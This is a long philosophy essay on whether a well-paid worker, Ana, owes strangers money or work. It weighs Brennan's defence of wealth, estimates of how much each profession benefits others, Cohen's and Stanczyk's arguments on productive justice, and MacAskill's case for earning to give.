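Adam Smith explained how people who care mainly about themselves can end up serving one another. His best-known passage on this, from *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), appears in the Online Library of Liberty's *Adam Smith on the Butcher, the Brewer, and the Baker*. He wrote that people get their dinner from the butcher's, brewer's and baker's "regard to their own interest", not from their benevolence. Suppose a loaf costs the baker $4 to make, he sells it for $5, and the customer would have paid up to $7. The baker gains $1 and the customer gains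 $2, although neither was trying to help the other. A baker who gets rich this way has probably made many people slightly better off.

In *Why It's OK to Want to Be Rich*, the American philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people who make more money generally do more for others, and that an ordinary wage earner is already "giving back" by doing her job. In an interview about the book, he says that other people will give something up to have you do your job, while hardly anyone will give anything up to have you play the guitar as a hobby. A painter whose pictures nobody buys may be an unrecognized genius, but she may also be doing something only she enjoys.

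Brennan makes an exception for money people get by cheating or lobbying for subsidies, and he admits that government spending on education inflates his own pay. He thinks nobody is born into "a perpetual debt to society", but that the more money people have, the more they should help others. In *Luxury and Louis CK's Really Evil Life* (FEE 2015), a chapter cut from an earlier book, he accepts a limited duty of rescue. He objects to the idea that people have to give money away to make up for having earned it. Anyone who thinks Ana's job cancels her duty to give goes further than Brennan does.

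### What others gain after paying her

Ana's work can repay others only if it is worth more to them than they pay her for it. Suppose it is worth $260,000 a year to her firm and its clients, and the firm pays her $250,000 before tax. Her high pay is evidence that she contributes a lot, but other people are only $10,000 better off, and only that $10,000 could count as giving back.

Most employees probably add little value beyond what they are paid, because firms that compete for workers bid wages up towards what each worker adds. Brennan guesses that his own work is worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year and that he captures "almost all of that".

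He thinks that big entrepreneurs are different, and relies on a 2004 paper in which the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the benefit of new technology goes to the firms that introduce it. If a new process lets a firm make a shirt for $9 instead of $10, the firm can keep charging $10 and pocket the extra dollar until rivals copy the process and push the price down to $9. So when productivity grows quickly, profits should rise if innovators keep most of the gains, and prices should fall if they don't.

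Nordhaus studied American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and found that nearly all the gains from innovation went into lower prices. He estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the gain at first, and that competition removes about a fifth of their remaining share each year. If an innovation saves a dollar every year, the innovator gets 7 cents in the first year, 5.6 cents in the second and about 35 cents in all, while customers go on saving. Giving less weight to savings in the distant future, Nordhaus put the innovators' overall share at 2.2%. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the work to major industries and again found that innovators keep only a tiny fraction.

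Brennan applies the 2% to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, and says Bezos contributes more to humanity in a day than a schoolteacher does in her whole life. The estimate can't support such a specific claim because it is an average for the whole economy. It also counts all productivity growth, including growth that began in public laboratories or with an employee who found a better way to stack boxes, so the people who kept the 2% did not produce the other 98% on their own. The estimate has little bearing on Ana unless she invents something.

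### What different professions do for everyone else

Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2017), in *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, tried to estimate how much each well-paid profession benefits or costs everyone else, over and above what its members earn. Economists call such effects externalities. For each profession, they looked for a published estimate of its total effect on others and divided it by what the profession earns. These figures come from a 2015 draft of the article:

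| Profession | Share of all US income | Effect on others, as a share of all income | Effect on others per dollar earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | 4.3% | −1.4% | −$0.33 |
| Law | 2.1% | −0.2% | −$0.10 |
| Engineering | 3.9% | +0.6% | +$0.15 |
| Teaching | 3.2% | +7.3% | +$2.28 |
| Research | 1.8% | +16.7% | +$9.28 |

The teaching figure starts from evidence that an extra year of school raises a person's earnings by about 10.5%, then subtracts what teachers earn. Lockwood gives a simpler example in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Inequality Economics*. Replacing a bad teacher with an average one adds about $250,000 to a class's future earnings for each year of teaching, and hardly any of that goes to the teacher. The research figure is based on how much people would pay for the extra years of life that medical research has given them. The law and engineering figures come from one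 comparison of economic growth in countries with different numbers of law and engineering students.

For finance, they counted as a loss the fees that investors pay fund managers to try to beat the market, minus what it would cost simply to track it. Investors pay these fees voluntarily, but the trading they pay for can move wealth without creating any. Suppose Ana, a fund manager, buys shares at $48 just before good news takes them to $50. Her client gains $2 per share and the seller misses out on the same amount. Ana and her client are both pleased, but the client's gain came from the seller.

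Some trading creates wealth, because accurate share prices help direct money to the companies that can use it best. Lockwood and colleagues treated all the extra fees as waste, partly because an early version of a study by Jennie Bai, Thomas Philippon and Alexi Savov had found that prices were no better at predicting companies' earnings than they had been in 1960. But in the version they published in 2016, Bai, Philippon and Savov reported that prices had become better at predicting earnings three to five years ahead. So the finance figure is probably too pessimistic. The economist Luigi Zingales (2015) told fellow finance scholars that their view of the benefits of finance was "inflated", but he had no doubt that a developed economy needs a sophisticated financial sector.

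Taken literally, the table implies that Ana would cost other people about $83,000 a year as a trader, because she would contribute $167,000 and earn $250,000 before tax. If she earned $105,000 at the laboratory, other people would gain about $970,000. She would therefore repay others only in the lower-paid job, which is the opposite of what Brennan's generalization predicts. This also raises a difficulty for Joseph Carens's proposal that people let market wages guide how they contribute to society.

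The table is only a rough guide, though. Lockwood and colleagues call their figures "highly uncertain extrapolations". With their lowest estimate for research, the gain from Ana's laboratory work falls from $970,000 to about $158,000. They put medicine at zero because they could find no estimate for it. In *Which professions are paid too much given their value to society?* (2017), the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours guesses that most of the effects are smaller than estimated but that the professions are in roughly the right order.

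The figures are also averages, whereas Ana needs to know what difference one more trader or researcher makes. If every baker quit, many people would go hungry. If one quit, the others would bake a little more. The same applies to harm, since a financial sector can be valuable as a whole and still have more traders than it needs. 80,000 Hours adds that when one more person enters a profession, wages fall slightly and somebody else may leave or never join, so the profession grows by less than one worker. (How much this matters to Ana depends partly on who would take the job if she didn't.)

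Newer evidence is more favorable to some of the rich. In *Externalities and the Taxation of Top Earners*, Kleven (2025) uses a study of what happened to firms and markets when top entrepreneurs moved abroad. He infers that if top earners' incomes rise by 10%, everyone else's rise by about 1.1%. If top earners receive a fifth of all income, as the richest 1% of Americans roughly do, other people gain about 44 cents for each extra dollar top earners receive.

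Nordhaus's 2.2% implies a far larger gain, about $44 for other people for every dollar that innovators keep. The two estimates measure different things. Kleven looks at other people's earnings, so he would miss much of what customers gain from cheaper or better products. He also warns that his estimate needs more evidence. Both estimates support Brennan's view of people who found successful companies, but we can't learn much about traders from entrepreneurs who emigrate.

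### Paying people back and helping people in need

Even if the facts were much better for Ana, and her work as a trader gave other people $100,000 a year more than she earned, that wouldn't excuse her from helping a child with malaria.

You owe a duty of repayment to particular people because of something they did for you, and it ends when you have repaid them. If Ana borrows $40 from a colleague and returns it, she owes him nothing more. A duty of aid depends instead on someone's need and on what it would take to meet it. In Singer's pond example, the man has never borrowed anything from the drowning child, but he can't excuse himself from saving the child by saying that he has paid his bills, or even that he is a surgeon who saved five patients that morning and charged them less than they were willing to pay.

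Most of the people Ana could help with her money were not party to any of her trades. They are in a similar position to the beggar in Smith's passage. Smith remarked that only a beggar chooses to depend mainly on other people's benevolence, and a beggar does so because he has little to sell. Self-interest gives the baker a reason to serve anyone who can pay, but no reason to serve a family with no money. Smith's mechanism therefore explains why Ana's clients don't need her charity and also why very poor people might.

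A dollar's worth of benefit also does less good when it goes to someone well off. If Ana's work made her clients $100,000 better off in total, spread in small amounts among people living on $80,000 a year each, their welfare would rise by about 1.25 units under the logarithmic model. Giving 100 very poor people $1,000 each would raise welfare by about 69 units. 80,000 Hours similarly counts a dollar for a random American as one unit of good and estimates that a dollar for mosquito nets does 80 units. On those figures, someone who earns $100,000 and donates a tenth of it for nets does $800,000 worth of good, nearly as much as the largest estimated benefit from any of the jobs.

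A defender of Ana could set aside repayment and argue that everyone has a duty to do a fair share of good, whether at work or by giving money. This is partly convincing, because if she took the laboratory job and helped to develop a better test for tuberculosis, she would have done something for poor strangers. She would also have given up $100,000 a year to do it, which Pummer could count among her past sacrifices. The argument is weaker for the trading job. That job may be exhausting, but the firm already pays her for that, and few of the people who benefit from her work are poor.

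Brennan also argues that people help others by spending and investing, not only by working. He points out that South Korea and Taiwan grew rich by selling things to people in rich countries, not through handouts. So he thinks buying phones and DVD players does more to reduce poverty than donating. He quotes the philosopher Bas van der Vossen, who warns that if people gave away the money they now spend on jewellery, jewellers and their suppliers would lose their jobs and the whole world would become poorer.

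Trade probably did far more for South Korea than charity, but it took millions of customers several decades. That doesn't show that Ana's next $1,000 will do more good if she spends it on curtains for a seaside house than if she donates it. People who receive donations also spend them, as the Kenyan families who received cash did. If Ana donates the money she would have spent on a necklace, a jeweller loses one sale, but a shopkeeper in Kenya gains several.

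The argument about investment is better. Brennan says that money in a retirement account helps to build the businesses that will make people richer later, so fewer of them will need rescuing. In a review for the Independent Institute, the economist Christopher Coyne presents this as a real trade-off, but notes that Brennan thinks many people should give more than they do. The argument supports investing some of Ana's money instead of donating it, especially in a poor country where companies find it hard to borrow. It doesn't justify buying the house, and investing won't help a child who will die this year.

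### Luck and inherited institutions

Some critics would deny that Ana's salary measures her own contribution. Brennan himself supplies much of the evidence for this. He remarks that he and his interviewers talk for a living, and earn more for it than almost anyone in history, because of past investments "that we did not engage in". He estimates that in 1900 the average American lived on $4,000 or $5,000 a year in today's money. He also thinks that rich countries are rich mainly because of good institutions, such as secure property rights, honest governments and open markets. Ana built none of these institutions, and someone just as clever and hard-working would earn far less in a country without them.

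Brennan seems to be right that this doesn't put Ana in debt to society. If a stranger paints your fence without asking, you don't owe him payment. Most of the people who built the institutions are dead, and Ana's taxes help to maintain what they built. Even if she did owe something for the institutions, she would owe it mainly to the people who maintain them. A child in Chad had no part in creating Wall Street, so such a debt wouldn't explain well why Ana should pay for the child's malaria medicine.

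Luck matters more as a reply to the claim that Ana deserves every dollar because she produced it. Someone who finds $100 in the street has less reason to complain about sharing it than someone who earned it by digging ditches all day. Ana is somewhere between the two because she works hard for her salary but much of it depends on where and when she was born.

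## Do people owe others a share of their work?

Most of Ana's possible duties to strangers discussed so far have been duties to give money. But money can only help cure malaria if somebody makes the medicine, ships it and hands it out. If everyone who could do that work traded shares instead, there would be no medicine for Ana's donations to buy.

Berkey explains in *Productive Justice* that political philosophers in the late twentieth century mostly asked how a society should divide its resources, and said little about who would produce them. More recent theorists start from production. For example, if people have a right to see a doctor, some people have to become doctors. Productive justice is about which goods and services a society must produce, who has to do the work, and what the state may do to get it done.

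### The doctor who would rather garden

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a woman who could work as either a doctor or a gardener. As a doctor she would do a great deal for badly off people, far more than she would as a gardener. To use invented numbers, suppose her society pays everyone $50,000. At that salary she would rather garden, but she would practise medicine for $110,000. Even on $50,000, she would enjoy medicine more than most people enjoy their jobs, so as a doctor she would still be better off than most of them.

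Egalitarians tend to want three things that seem to conflict here:

- equality, which in this case means equal pay;
- mutual benefit, which Cohen called Pareto-optimality: if a society can make some people better off without making anyone worse off, it should;
- free choice of occupation.

| What the society does | What she does | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pays everyone $50,000 and lets people choose | Gardens | Mutual benefit, since she and her patients would both prefer her to practise for $110,000 |
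| Pays her $110,000 to be a doctor | Practises medicine | Equality |
| Forces her to be a doctor for $50,000 | Practises medicine | Free choice of occupation |

The political philosopher John Rawls accepted unequal pay when it leads capable people to do valuable work that they would otherwise not do. G. A. Cohen disagreed, using the example of a woman who would be a good doctor but would rather be a gardener unless doctors are paid more. He thought a society could have equal pay, free choice of jobs and the benefit of her medical work if she chose to be a doctor for the same pay as everyone else. In his view, it would be wrong of her to refuse, but nobody may force her. If everyone took this duty seriously, society would not need higher pay or threats to get such work done.

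*Get a Job and Pay Your Taxes!* (Brennan, 2023) describes the test Cohen applied to demands for extra pay. A policeman can sensibly tell a family to pay a ransom because the kidnapper won't release their child otherwise. The kidnapper can't use the same argument to justify taking the money, since he is the one keeping the child. Cohen thought talented people who won't use their talents without a bonus are in a similar position to the kidnapper. The comparison seems a little unfair, because a kidnapper has no right to keep the child, whereas a talented woman who would rather garden may well have a right to do so. But it does show that other people can have a good reason to pay her even if she has no good reason to insist on it.

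Cohen's duty also takes workers' own interests into account. He wanted to equalize the benefits and burdens of work as a whole, so someone who hated medicine could ask for more money or shorter hours. He also allowed a personal prerogative and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor*, didn't think anyone has to be merely an "engine for the welfare of other people".

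In Ana's case the higher pay goes with what is probably the less useful job. Rawls's argument could justify paying her more to work at the laboratory, but it can't justify a trading salary that draws her away from it. Cohen would say she ought to take the laboratory job, because she would still be better off than most people on $80,000. (In his ideal society she would probably earn less than that in either job.)

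### Objections to Cohen

Paula Casal argues that people in a society with Cohen's ethos wouldn't really have free choice of occupation. Her worry may be that the gardener's neighbours would think she was letting patients suffer, and that she would think so too if she shared their ethos. But people can be free to do things they ought not to do, such as ending a long friendship by text message. They can also freely choose a job because they think it is right, like White's student who becomes a rural doctor. Casal's objection is stronger if neighbours shun anyone who picks the wrong job, since that pressure can be as hard to resist as a fine.

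Cécile Fabre asks, in effect, why the state may not enforce the duty. If sick people will otherwise go without care that justice entitles them to, it is odd to say that the only doctor who could help has a duty to treat them but may not be forced to. States already force people to pay taxes for hospitals. Cohen could reply that deciding what work someone does for forty years is a much greater intrusion than taking part of her pay. That is a good reason not to force anyone to practise medicine for a whole career, though it is a weaker objection to requiring two years.

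The political theorist Markus Furendal has found a problem within Cohen's own theory, and Stockholm University's page *Markus Furendal* summarizes it. Cohen claimed that justice is the same thing as equality. If so, a society where everyone is equally badly off is as just as one where everyone is equally well off. The woman can garden for $50,000 without making pay any less equal, so it is hard to see how she acts unjustly. Furendal thinks that a duty to use one's talents must rest partly on concern for how well people's lives go. This seems right, and Cohen could accept it without giving up much, since most people would object to her gardening because of her patients, not because of anyone's relative income.

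### A right to see a doctor

Someone who doesn't believe in equal incomes might think that none of this is their problem. But Lucas Stanczyk pointed out in 2012 that a similar conflict arises for anyone who thinks that people have a right to basic medical care or schooling. Many people believe all of these claims, which he thinks can't all be true:

1. People do nothing unjust by choosing any legal job they like.
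2. The state may not assign people to jobs, except to protect basic liberties, as when it conscripts soldiers to defend the country.
3. Justice requires a society to provide more than basic liberties, including things like medical care, education and food.

Suppose a poor region has almost no doctors. No doctor has to move there (claim 1), and nobody may send one (claim 2). Then nobody has failed to do what justice requires, so it is hard to explain why the lack of care is an injustice rather than bad luck.

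Higher pay could draw doctors there, but Stanczyk argues that many poor countries can't compete with salaries abroad. Rich countries often could pay enough, but they may have more urgent uses for the money, and higher pay would widen the already large income gap between doctors and their poorest patients. Berkey adds that in some cases no salary might attract enough people. Such cases may be rare, but it would be strange if people's right to medical care depended on there being none.

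Stanczyk gives up claim 2. He thinks a state may pay for people's medical training and then require them to work for a while where doctors are scarce, as long as it shares the burden fairly. It may also stop newly trained doctors from emigrating for a time. He argues that this respects free choice of occupation because anyone who objects can choose a different profession. (He isn't generally keen on making people work. Stanczyk (2012), in *From Each*, also argues that the state should not normally make income support conditional on having a job.)

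Berkey objects that compulsory service may lead people to choose other careers. In one hypothetical case, a country trains the 1,000 doctors it needs each year, but too many of them settle in wealthy cities. The government introduces two years of compulsory service and bans new doctors from emigrating during that time. Some students who would have studied medicine now study something else, and the country trains only 800 doctors a year. Even if all 800 go wherever the government sends them, many people will still have no doctor. The government might be able to make up the other 200 only by conscripting people into medical school, which hardly anyone would accept.

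Berkey therefore gives up claim 1 and concludes that people can have a duty to do needed work even when nobody forces them to. He also finds it hard to see how someone could accept forcing people into a profession but deny that they can have a duty to enter it voluntarily. This is a fair challenge, since a duty is usually much easier to live with than being forced.

Stanczyk has since found compulsory service harder to justify. In *Managing skilled migration* (2016), he argues that a student's consent isn't enough to justify it. If you signed a contract to stay in his house for two years, the police couldn't make you stay, because people can't sign away a liberty as basic as freedom of movement. He thinks other people's basic needs might justify restricting that freedom. But a patient with kidney failure has a very basic need too, and liberals don't think the state may take a healthy person's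 kidney. He still believes compulsory service is sometimes permissible but says nobody has adequately explained why. Berkey's voluntary duty avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require the state to restrict anyone's liberty.

Berkey's argument has its own gap, since it doesn't identify who has the duty. If 5,000 people could fill the 200 missing places, each of them can say that someone else should do it. They can't easily take turns, because it takes years to become a doctor. The duty might fall on whoever would mind the work least or do it best, but people could easily deceive themselves about both.

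Stanczyk seems to think that Ana does nothing unjust by becoming a trader, unless the law requires her to serve elsewhere first. On Berkey's view, she might be acting unjustly. If the laboratory provides part of the basic health care that people have a right to, and nobody else suitable will take the post, she may be obliged to take it. If ten equally good candidates have applied, it is much harder to say that she in particular must.

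### How much work is a fair share?

Karl Marx's slogan was "from each according to their ability, to each according to their needs". A reasonable reading of the first half is that people should do a fair share of work, where it helps others most. Taken literally, it could require people to do as much useful work as they possibly can, which is hardly more plausible than requiring them to give away nearly everything they own. Fair shares need not mean equal hours. If an hour of clearing sewers is twice as unpleasant as an hour of shelving library books, the sewer worker might owe twenty hours a week and the librarian forty. Ana would owe an ordinary working week, probably at the laboratory.

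Joseph Carens thinks that, all else equal, people should do whatever work commands the highest market price, because this tends to be the work others value most. On this view, Ana should work as a trader and earn $250,000 before tax. But Carens also thinks that people have a duty to share the proceeds of their work equally, so she should keep no more than an equal share.

Furendal (2017), in *Defining the duty to contribute*, criticizes this measure's two assumptions, that wages accurately reflect supply and demand and that prices accurately reflect social value. The estimates for teaching and finance give some reason to doubt the second assumption. He also objects that much necessary work is unpaid. By this measure, a man who spends ten years looking after his disabled mother would have contributed nothing, while a neighbour who designed slot machines would have done his share. This objection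 seems decisive against using wages as the only measure, although they could still help someone choose between two ordinary paid jobs.

Furendal's (2025) own account, in *Reciprocity, Burden-Sharing, and the Individual Duty of Productive Justice*, combines the idea of sharing burdens with the idea of giving something back for what one receives. Furendal argues that until everyone has what they are due, everyone must make an equally good effort, relative to their ability, to do the necessary work. A nurse with a bad back who manages three days a week may be making as good an effort as a healthy colleague who works five. Once everyone has what they are due, people owe further work only if they want a share of what others go on to produce.

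Suppose meeting everyone's needs takes each person twenty hours of work a week. Most people then work another fifteen hours to provide one another with restaurant meals, concerts and boats. If Ana wants to eat in the restaurants, she has to do something for the people who cook. But someone who is happy to spend her afternoons on the beach can stop after twenty hours, because she isn't using what the extra work provides. Everyone has to help meet people's needs, but they can choose whether to work for more. This partly answers critics who say that a duty to work favours one idea of the good life over others.

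In practice it may be hard to opt out completely, since even beachcombers benefit when other people's extra work leads to safer roads or better medicines. Nobody can opt out yet, because no society has reached the point where everyone has what they are due. Even in a society that had, Ana could not opt out, because she wants other people to build her a house by the sea.

### Does Ana own her labour?

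Robert Nozick, the American libertarian, would object to all of this. Libertarians generally hold that people own their bodies and talents much as they own their property, so nobody else has a claim to their work. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that anyone who rejects forced labour must also reject taxes that redistribute income. Ana would pay about $70,000 of her $250,000 in tax. If all of it went to other people, she would in effect work for them from New Year until the second week of April. Nozick would ask why the state may take what she earns in those months if it may not make her spend them scrubbing hospital floors.

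One answer to Nozick's comparison of taxes to forced labour is that a taxpayer can still choose what work she does, where and for how long, whereas a forced labourer can't avoid the work by changing occupation. But this answer doesn't help Stanczyk much, because people in compulsory service are told where to work. Others are sure that some redistributive taxes are just, so if taxes are like forced labour, they will conclude that a little forced labour can be just too.

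Either way, self-ownership limits what other people may force Ana to do, which is different from what she ought to do. Cohen agreed with Nozick that the state may not force the gardener to practise medicine. To show that the gardener has no duty to do so either, a libertarian needs a further argument, such as Narveson's, and would face the same objections he does.

### Bad jobs and unjust societies

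The most common argument for a general duty to work appeals to fair play. Nearly everyone depends on shoes, bread and roads that other people produce. The political theorist Stuart White argues that anyone who takes a share of these things without making a decent contribution in return exploits those who do. Cholbi (2018), in *The Duty to Work*, grants the argument but thinks it applies to very few people in rich countries, because the bargain has to be fair to both sides. The job has to do other people more good than harm, make the worker better off than she would be without it, and pay for her basic needs.

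Cholbi thinks many jobs fail these tests. If teachers, subway operators and refuse collectors went on strike, a city would soon stop functioning, but he doubts that a strike by marketing directors would matter much to anyone. Some jobs, such as selling tobacco, do harm. Many others pay badly. At the time, half of American jobs paid $18 an hour or less, or about $36,000 a year, and Cholbi guessed that perhaps half of working Americans couldn't meet their basic needs from their pay. Workers can rarely do much about any of this, and nobody can have a duty to do what they are unable to do.

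Some of this seems exaggerated. His list of workers people could do without includes network architects, but a hospital would probably miss them if its computers failed. The general point is still reasonable, because it is hard to tell someone she owes society forty hours a week in a job that does nobody any good and doesn't cover her rent.

It is easier to tell Ana that she owes others a share of her work. Cholbi makes an exception for people who are well paid for clearly useful work, such as paediatricians, and the laboratory job seems to fit. Ana can't say she has no control over which job she does, because she has both offers. If the rough estimates for finance are right, trading wouldn't count as a fair contribution. Berkey's argument doesn't depend on fair play, so Cholbi's doesn't refute it. For example, someone with appendicitis needs a surgeon whether or not society has treated the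 surgeon fairly.

Tommie Shelby defends another exception. He argues that the United States has failed to provide even minimally just conditions for the mostly black residents of its poorest city neighbourhoods, so they don't wrong their fellow citizens if they live on welfare and refuse to work. Brennan thinks that anyone who agrees with Cohen has to reject excuses of this kind. He argues that since Cohen wouldn't accept "I don't want to" from the gardener, he shouldn't accept it from a poor person who turns down a dull job. Brennan says that most poor adults in rich countries could work, and that by Cohen's standards most of them ought to. He leaves open whether readers should accept this conclusion or give up Cohen's way of thinking.

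Brennan is right that reluctance excuses the poor no more than it excuses the rich. But Shelby's excuse for the poor is that society broke its side of the bargain first, not that they are reluctant to work. A tenant may likewise stop paying rent to a landlord who won't mend the roof. This seems to excuse people who have suffered injustice from jobs like stacking shelves, though they still have to pull a drowning child out of a pond.

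Ana has done well out of existing arrangements, so she can't use this excuse. Berkey suggests that she may owe more because she has benefited. If people whom society has treated unjustly don't have to do their usual share of the necessary work, somebody else has to do it, and it is fairest to ask those who have gained from the injustice.

### What would remain after automation?

All these arguments assume that people have to do the work. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, in *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, consider a future in which machines do most of it, including housework and other unpaid tasks. They think people could get most of what jobs now give them in other ways. The state could provide an income, and people could develop skills and find company and meaning through sport, art or religion. People would have few chances to do work that strangers need, but Althorpe and Finneron-Burns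 suspect this would matter less once people no longer depended on one another's work.

Machines may learn to change nappies and drive children to baseball practice, but children and old people also need somebody to love them or at least take an interest in them. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns expect this one kind of work to remain, because they think machines have no feelings and so can't meet that need. Their conclusion is debatable, since a lonely man who looks forward to talking to a machine every evening seems to be getting some of what he needs. But he may also want someone to care whether he is still there in the morning, and a machine without feelings can't do that.

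Women do most care work now, and extra free time might not change that. According to figures that Althorpe and Finneron-Burns cite, mothers in families where both parents have jobs spend 23 hours a week on childcare, and fathers spend 12. Even fathers who stay at home do slightly less than their employed partners, 19 hours compared with 21. If this continued after automation, women would go on working while men enjoyed their free time. So Althorpe and Finneron-Burns think that everyone should do an equal share of caring, perhaps through compulsory service. They admit that this would involve some coercion, but say that it would only restrict people who want to live off the care that others provide.

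They also acknowledge that some people would get carers with no talent for the work or interest in it. This seems more serious for their proposal than they allow. They think people will still be needed because machines can't feel affection. But a government that makes Ana sit with an old man every Tuesday can't make her fond of him. A voluntary duty would suit this kind of work better, and Ana would have that duty however much money she had saved.

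### Workers and patients in different countries

Whether any of these duties extend to people abroad depends on their basis. If Ana owes work only to people who produce things for her, she owes hardly any to a child with malaria in Chad. If she owes it because people have a right to basic care that somebody must provide, the child's claim seems as strong as Ana's neighbour's. Anyone who thinks only fellow citizens have this right against one another would have to explain why living across a border removes the child's claim on Ana.

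The shortages are worse abroad. In 2000, Ghana trained 250 new nurses and lost 500 to emigration. The philosopher Gillian Brock thinks that poor but responsible governments may require graduates to serve for a year or two before they leave. Michael Blake, who debated her in a book on the subject, thinks that preventing people from leaving violates a basic human right in all but the most extreme emergencies. Brock's case also depends on factual assumptions that could be wrong. *Productive justice and compulsory service*, a 2016 article, lists three of them, which are that emigration makes deprivation worse, that benefits such as money sent home don't make up for the loss, and that compulsory service reduces the deprivation. The country that ended up with 800 doctors shows how the last assumption could fail.

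Stanczyk thinks that rich countries could solve much of the problem without anyone restricting emigration. They could train enough doctors of their own, as Norway has tried to do. They could also stop favouring skilled visa applicants and instead hold a lottery or put the poorest people first. *Medical Brain Drain* likewise argues that it is a mistake to judge limits on emigration without asking who is responsible for global inequality. This is persuasive, because it would be strange to expect a Ghanaian nurse to give up a much better life to help poor patients while expecting nothing of Ana, who is far richer and would have to give up less to help them.

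Stanczyk doubts that individual workers often have a duty to stay, because one nurse leaving rarely has much effect on a country's development. But a nurse who vaccinates thirty children a week makes a difference to those children, even if it never shows up in national statistics. The same is true of Ana's work at the laboratory, provided nobody else would do it equally well.

Ana wouldn't have to move to Chad to work for people there. She could help develop a cheaper test for tuberculosis at home, or she could trade shares and pay nurses' salaries. But her money can replace her own work only if there are nurses to hire. If there aren't, it may just move a nurse from one village to another, and the country will need people to train new nurses before her donations can do much good.

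## May one choose a career for the money?

Ana might be able to do paid work that people need but prefer to trade shares because it pays more. Or she might prefer the laboratory, while a friend tells her that she ought to trade anyway and give away the extra $100,000. In both cases, whether she may do what she prefers depends on how free people are to choose their careers and on who would do each job if she didn't.

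### Taking the job for herself

In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, Cholbi compares choosing a career to choosing whom to marry. In his example, Stella adores Truman, and her family and their friends hope the two will marry. Truman likes her but would be miserable as her husband. He is free to refuse to marry her, even though more people would be happy if he accepted, because the choice settles what sort of person he will become. Cholbi thinks the same is true of careers, so people may choose any career that isn't wrong in itself.

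The comparison is a little loose, because Stella presumably wants a husband who loves her, and Truman can't love her out of duty, whereas a tuberculosis patient doesn't mind whether the inventor of her test enjoyed the work. Cholbi also attaches the condition that people do a fair share of improving the world, by volunteering or giving if they can't do it in their jobs. So he might let Ana trade, but not keep everything she earns.

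Truman would lose a great deal by marrying Stella, so an ordinary personal prerogative would excuse him. Theron Pummer, in *Prudence-based permitting reasons and compensated altruism*, considers people who would lose nothing overall by helping others. Suppose you could spend your working life in medicine or in music. You would enjoy both equally, but medicine pays much more, so you would be better off as a doctor. You would also save many lives. Pummer thinks you may still choose music. Scheffler's multiplier can't explain why, since it only gives extra weight to a loss, and you would lose nothing overall by choosing medicine.

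Pummer's explanation is that you have permission to choose between options that differ in their valuable features, such as creativity and wealth. This permission is stronger the more the options differ and the more you care about the difference. Suppose two careers differed for you only in whether you wore red-tinted or green-tinted glasses, and you didn't care which. If you would save many lives only in the career with green glasses, you would have to choose it. Seana Shiffrin's argument that autonomy requires a wide range of acceptable options doesn't obviously give this result. Pummer denies that everyone needs some fixed amount of freedom.

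His judgment about the musician is plausible, though people may accept it partly because they assume somebody else would become a doctor instead. It is harder to be confident in that judgment if hundreds of patients would certainly die. He also doesn't say how to measure the strength of the permission.

Trading and laboratory work fill a person's days very differently, so Ana has a good case for choosing whichever she prefers. Wealth also counts as a valuable feature, so she has some permission to choose trading even if she mostly wants the pay. But being free to choose the job doesn't settle whether she may keep the pay, since she could give it away without changing careers.

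### MacAskill's argument for earning to give

Earning to give means taking a better-paid job in order to donate much of the pay. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, recommended something similar in the eighteenth century. The philosopher William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, argues that it usually does more good than working for a charity. In his example, Sophie can work as a doctor for a charity on $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 elsewhere, donate $100,000 and live on the same $50,000. His argument goes roughly like this:

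1. Sophie's donations could pay for another doctor to take her place at the charity, and for a second one as well.
2. She can give to the best charities, whereas she can work only for one that offers her a job. By one estimate, the best health programmes in poor countries do 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one.
3. If she later learns that another cause is more important, she can redirect her donations much more easily than she could change careers.
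4. If she turns down the charity job, somebody else will take it. Suppose she would save ten lives a week and her replacement would save nine. By taking the job, she saves only one more life a week than the charity would have saved without her.
5. If she turns down the well-paid job, whoever takes it will probably give away very little. So nearly all the good her donations do depends on her.

The fourth step is called replaceability. The difference someone makes by taking a job is the gap between what happens if she takes it and what would have happened if she didn't.

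MacAskill guesses that a typical graduate could donate enough to fund two charity workers, that their charities would be ten times as effective as the one she would have joined, and that half of her work there would have been done without her. He multiplies these together (2 × 10 × 2) and concludes that she would do 40 times as much good by donating as by working at the charity. But the factor of ten wouldn't apply to a doctor with an offer from one of the best charities, who would do only four times as much good by donating.

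### Who would replace Ana?

Suppose Ana's laboratory work would save 30 lives a year (an invented figure) and a $5,000 donation saves one. If she traded instead and gave away $100,000 a year, she would save 20. The table leaves out any harm from the trading itself. By the earlier rough estimates, donating about $1,000 worth of mosquito nets would offset the harm from a year of trading.

| If Ana doesn't take the job | Extra lives saved if she takes the laboratory job | Extra lives saved if she trades and donates |
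| --- | --- | --- |
| The laboratory hires someone 90% as good; the other trader gives nothing | 3 | 20 |
| The laboratory hires someone half as good; the other trader gives nothing | 15 | 20 |
| The laboratory hires someone half as good; the other trader gives $50,000 | 15 | 10 |
| The laboratory hires nobody; the other trader gives nothing | 30 | 20 |
| The laboratory hires someone 90% as good, who leaves a hospital where she saved 20 lives a year and nobody replaces her; the other trader gives nothing | 23 | 20 |

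If the other trader would give nothing and nobody else's job is affected, Ana does more good by trading as long as her replacement at the laboratory is more than a third as good as she is. The last row illustrates that filling one job can take someone away from another. MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than in his example.

The table's figures also depend on Ana continuing to give. She might burn out, fail as a trader, or spend years among rich colleagues and start to want what they have. If there were an even chance that she would keep the money, her expected 20 lives would fall to ten. MacAskill suggests that donors announce their plans publicly, so that backing out would be embarrassing, or even bind themselves legally to give.

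### Could Ana be required to trade?

MacAskill ranks careers by how much good they do but leaves open whether anyone has to choose the best one. Singer's principle would probably make that choice a duty. Ana could hardly reply that she can't afford it, because she would live on $80,000 in either job. She would, however, give up a working life in research.

Scheffler's prerogative gives her little room to refuse a career in trading. In the first row of the table, she would save 17 more people a year by trading, or 510 over thirty years. Even if that career were as bad for her as dying, she would have to give her own interests about 510 times as much weight as a stranger's to be allowed to refuse it.

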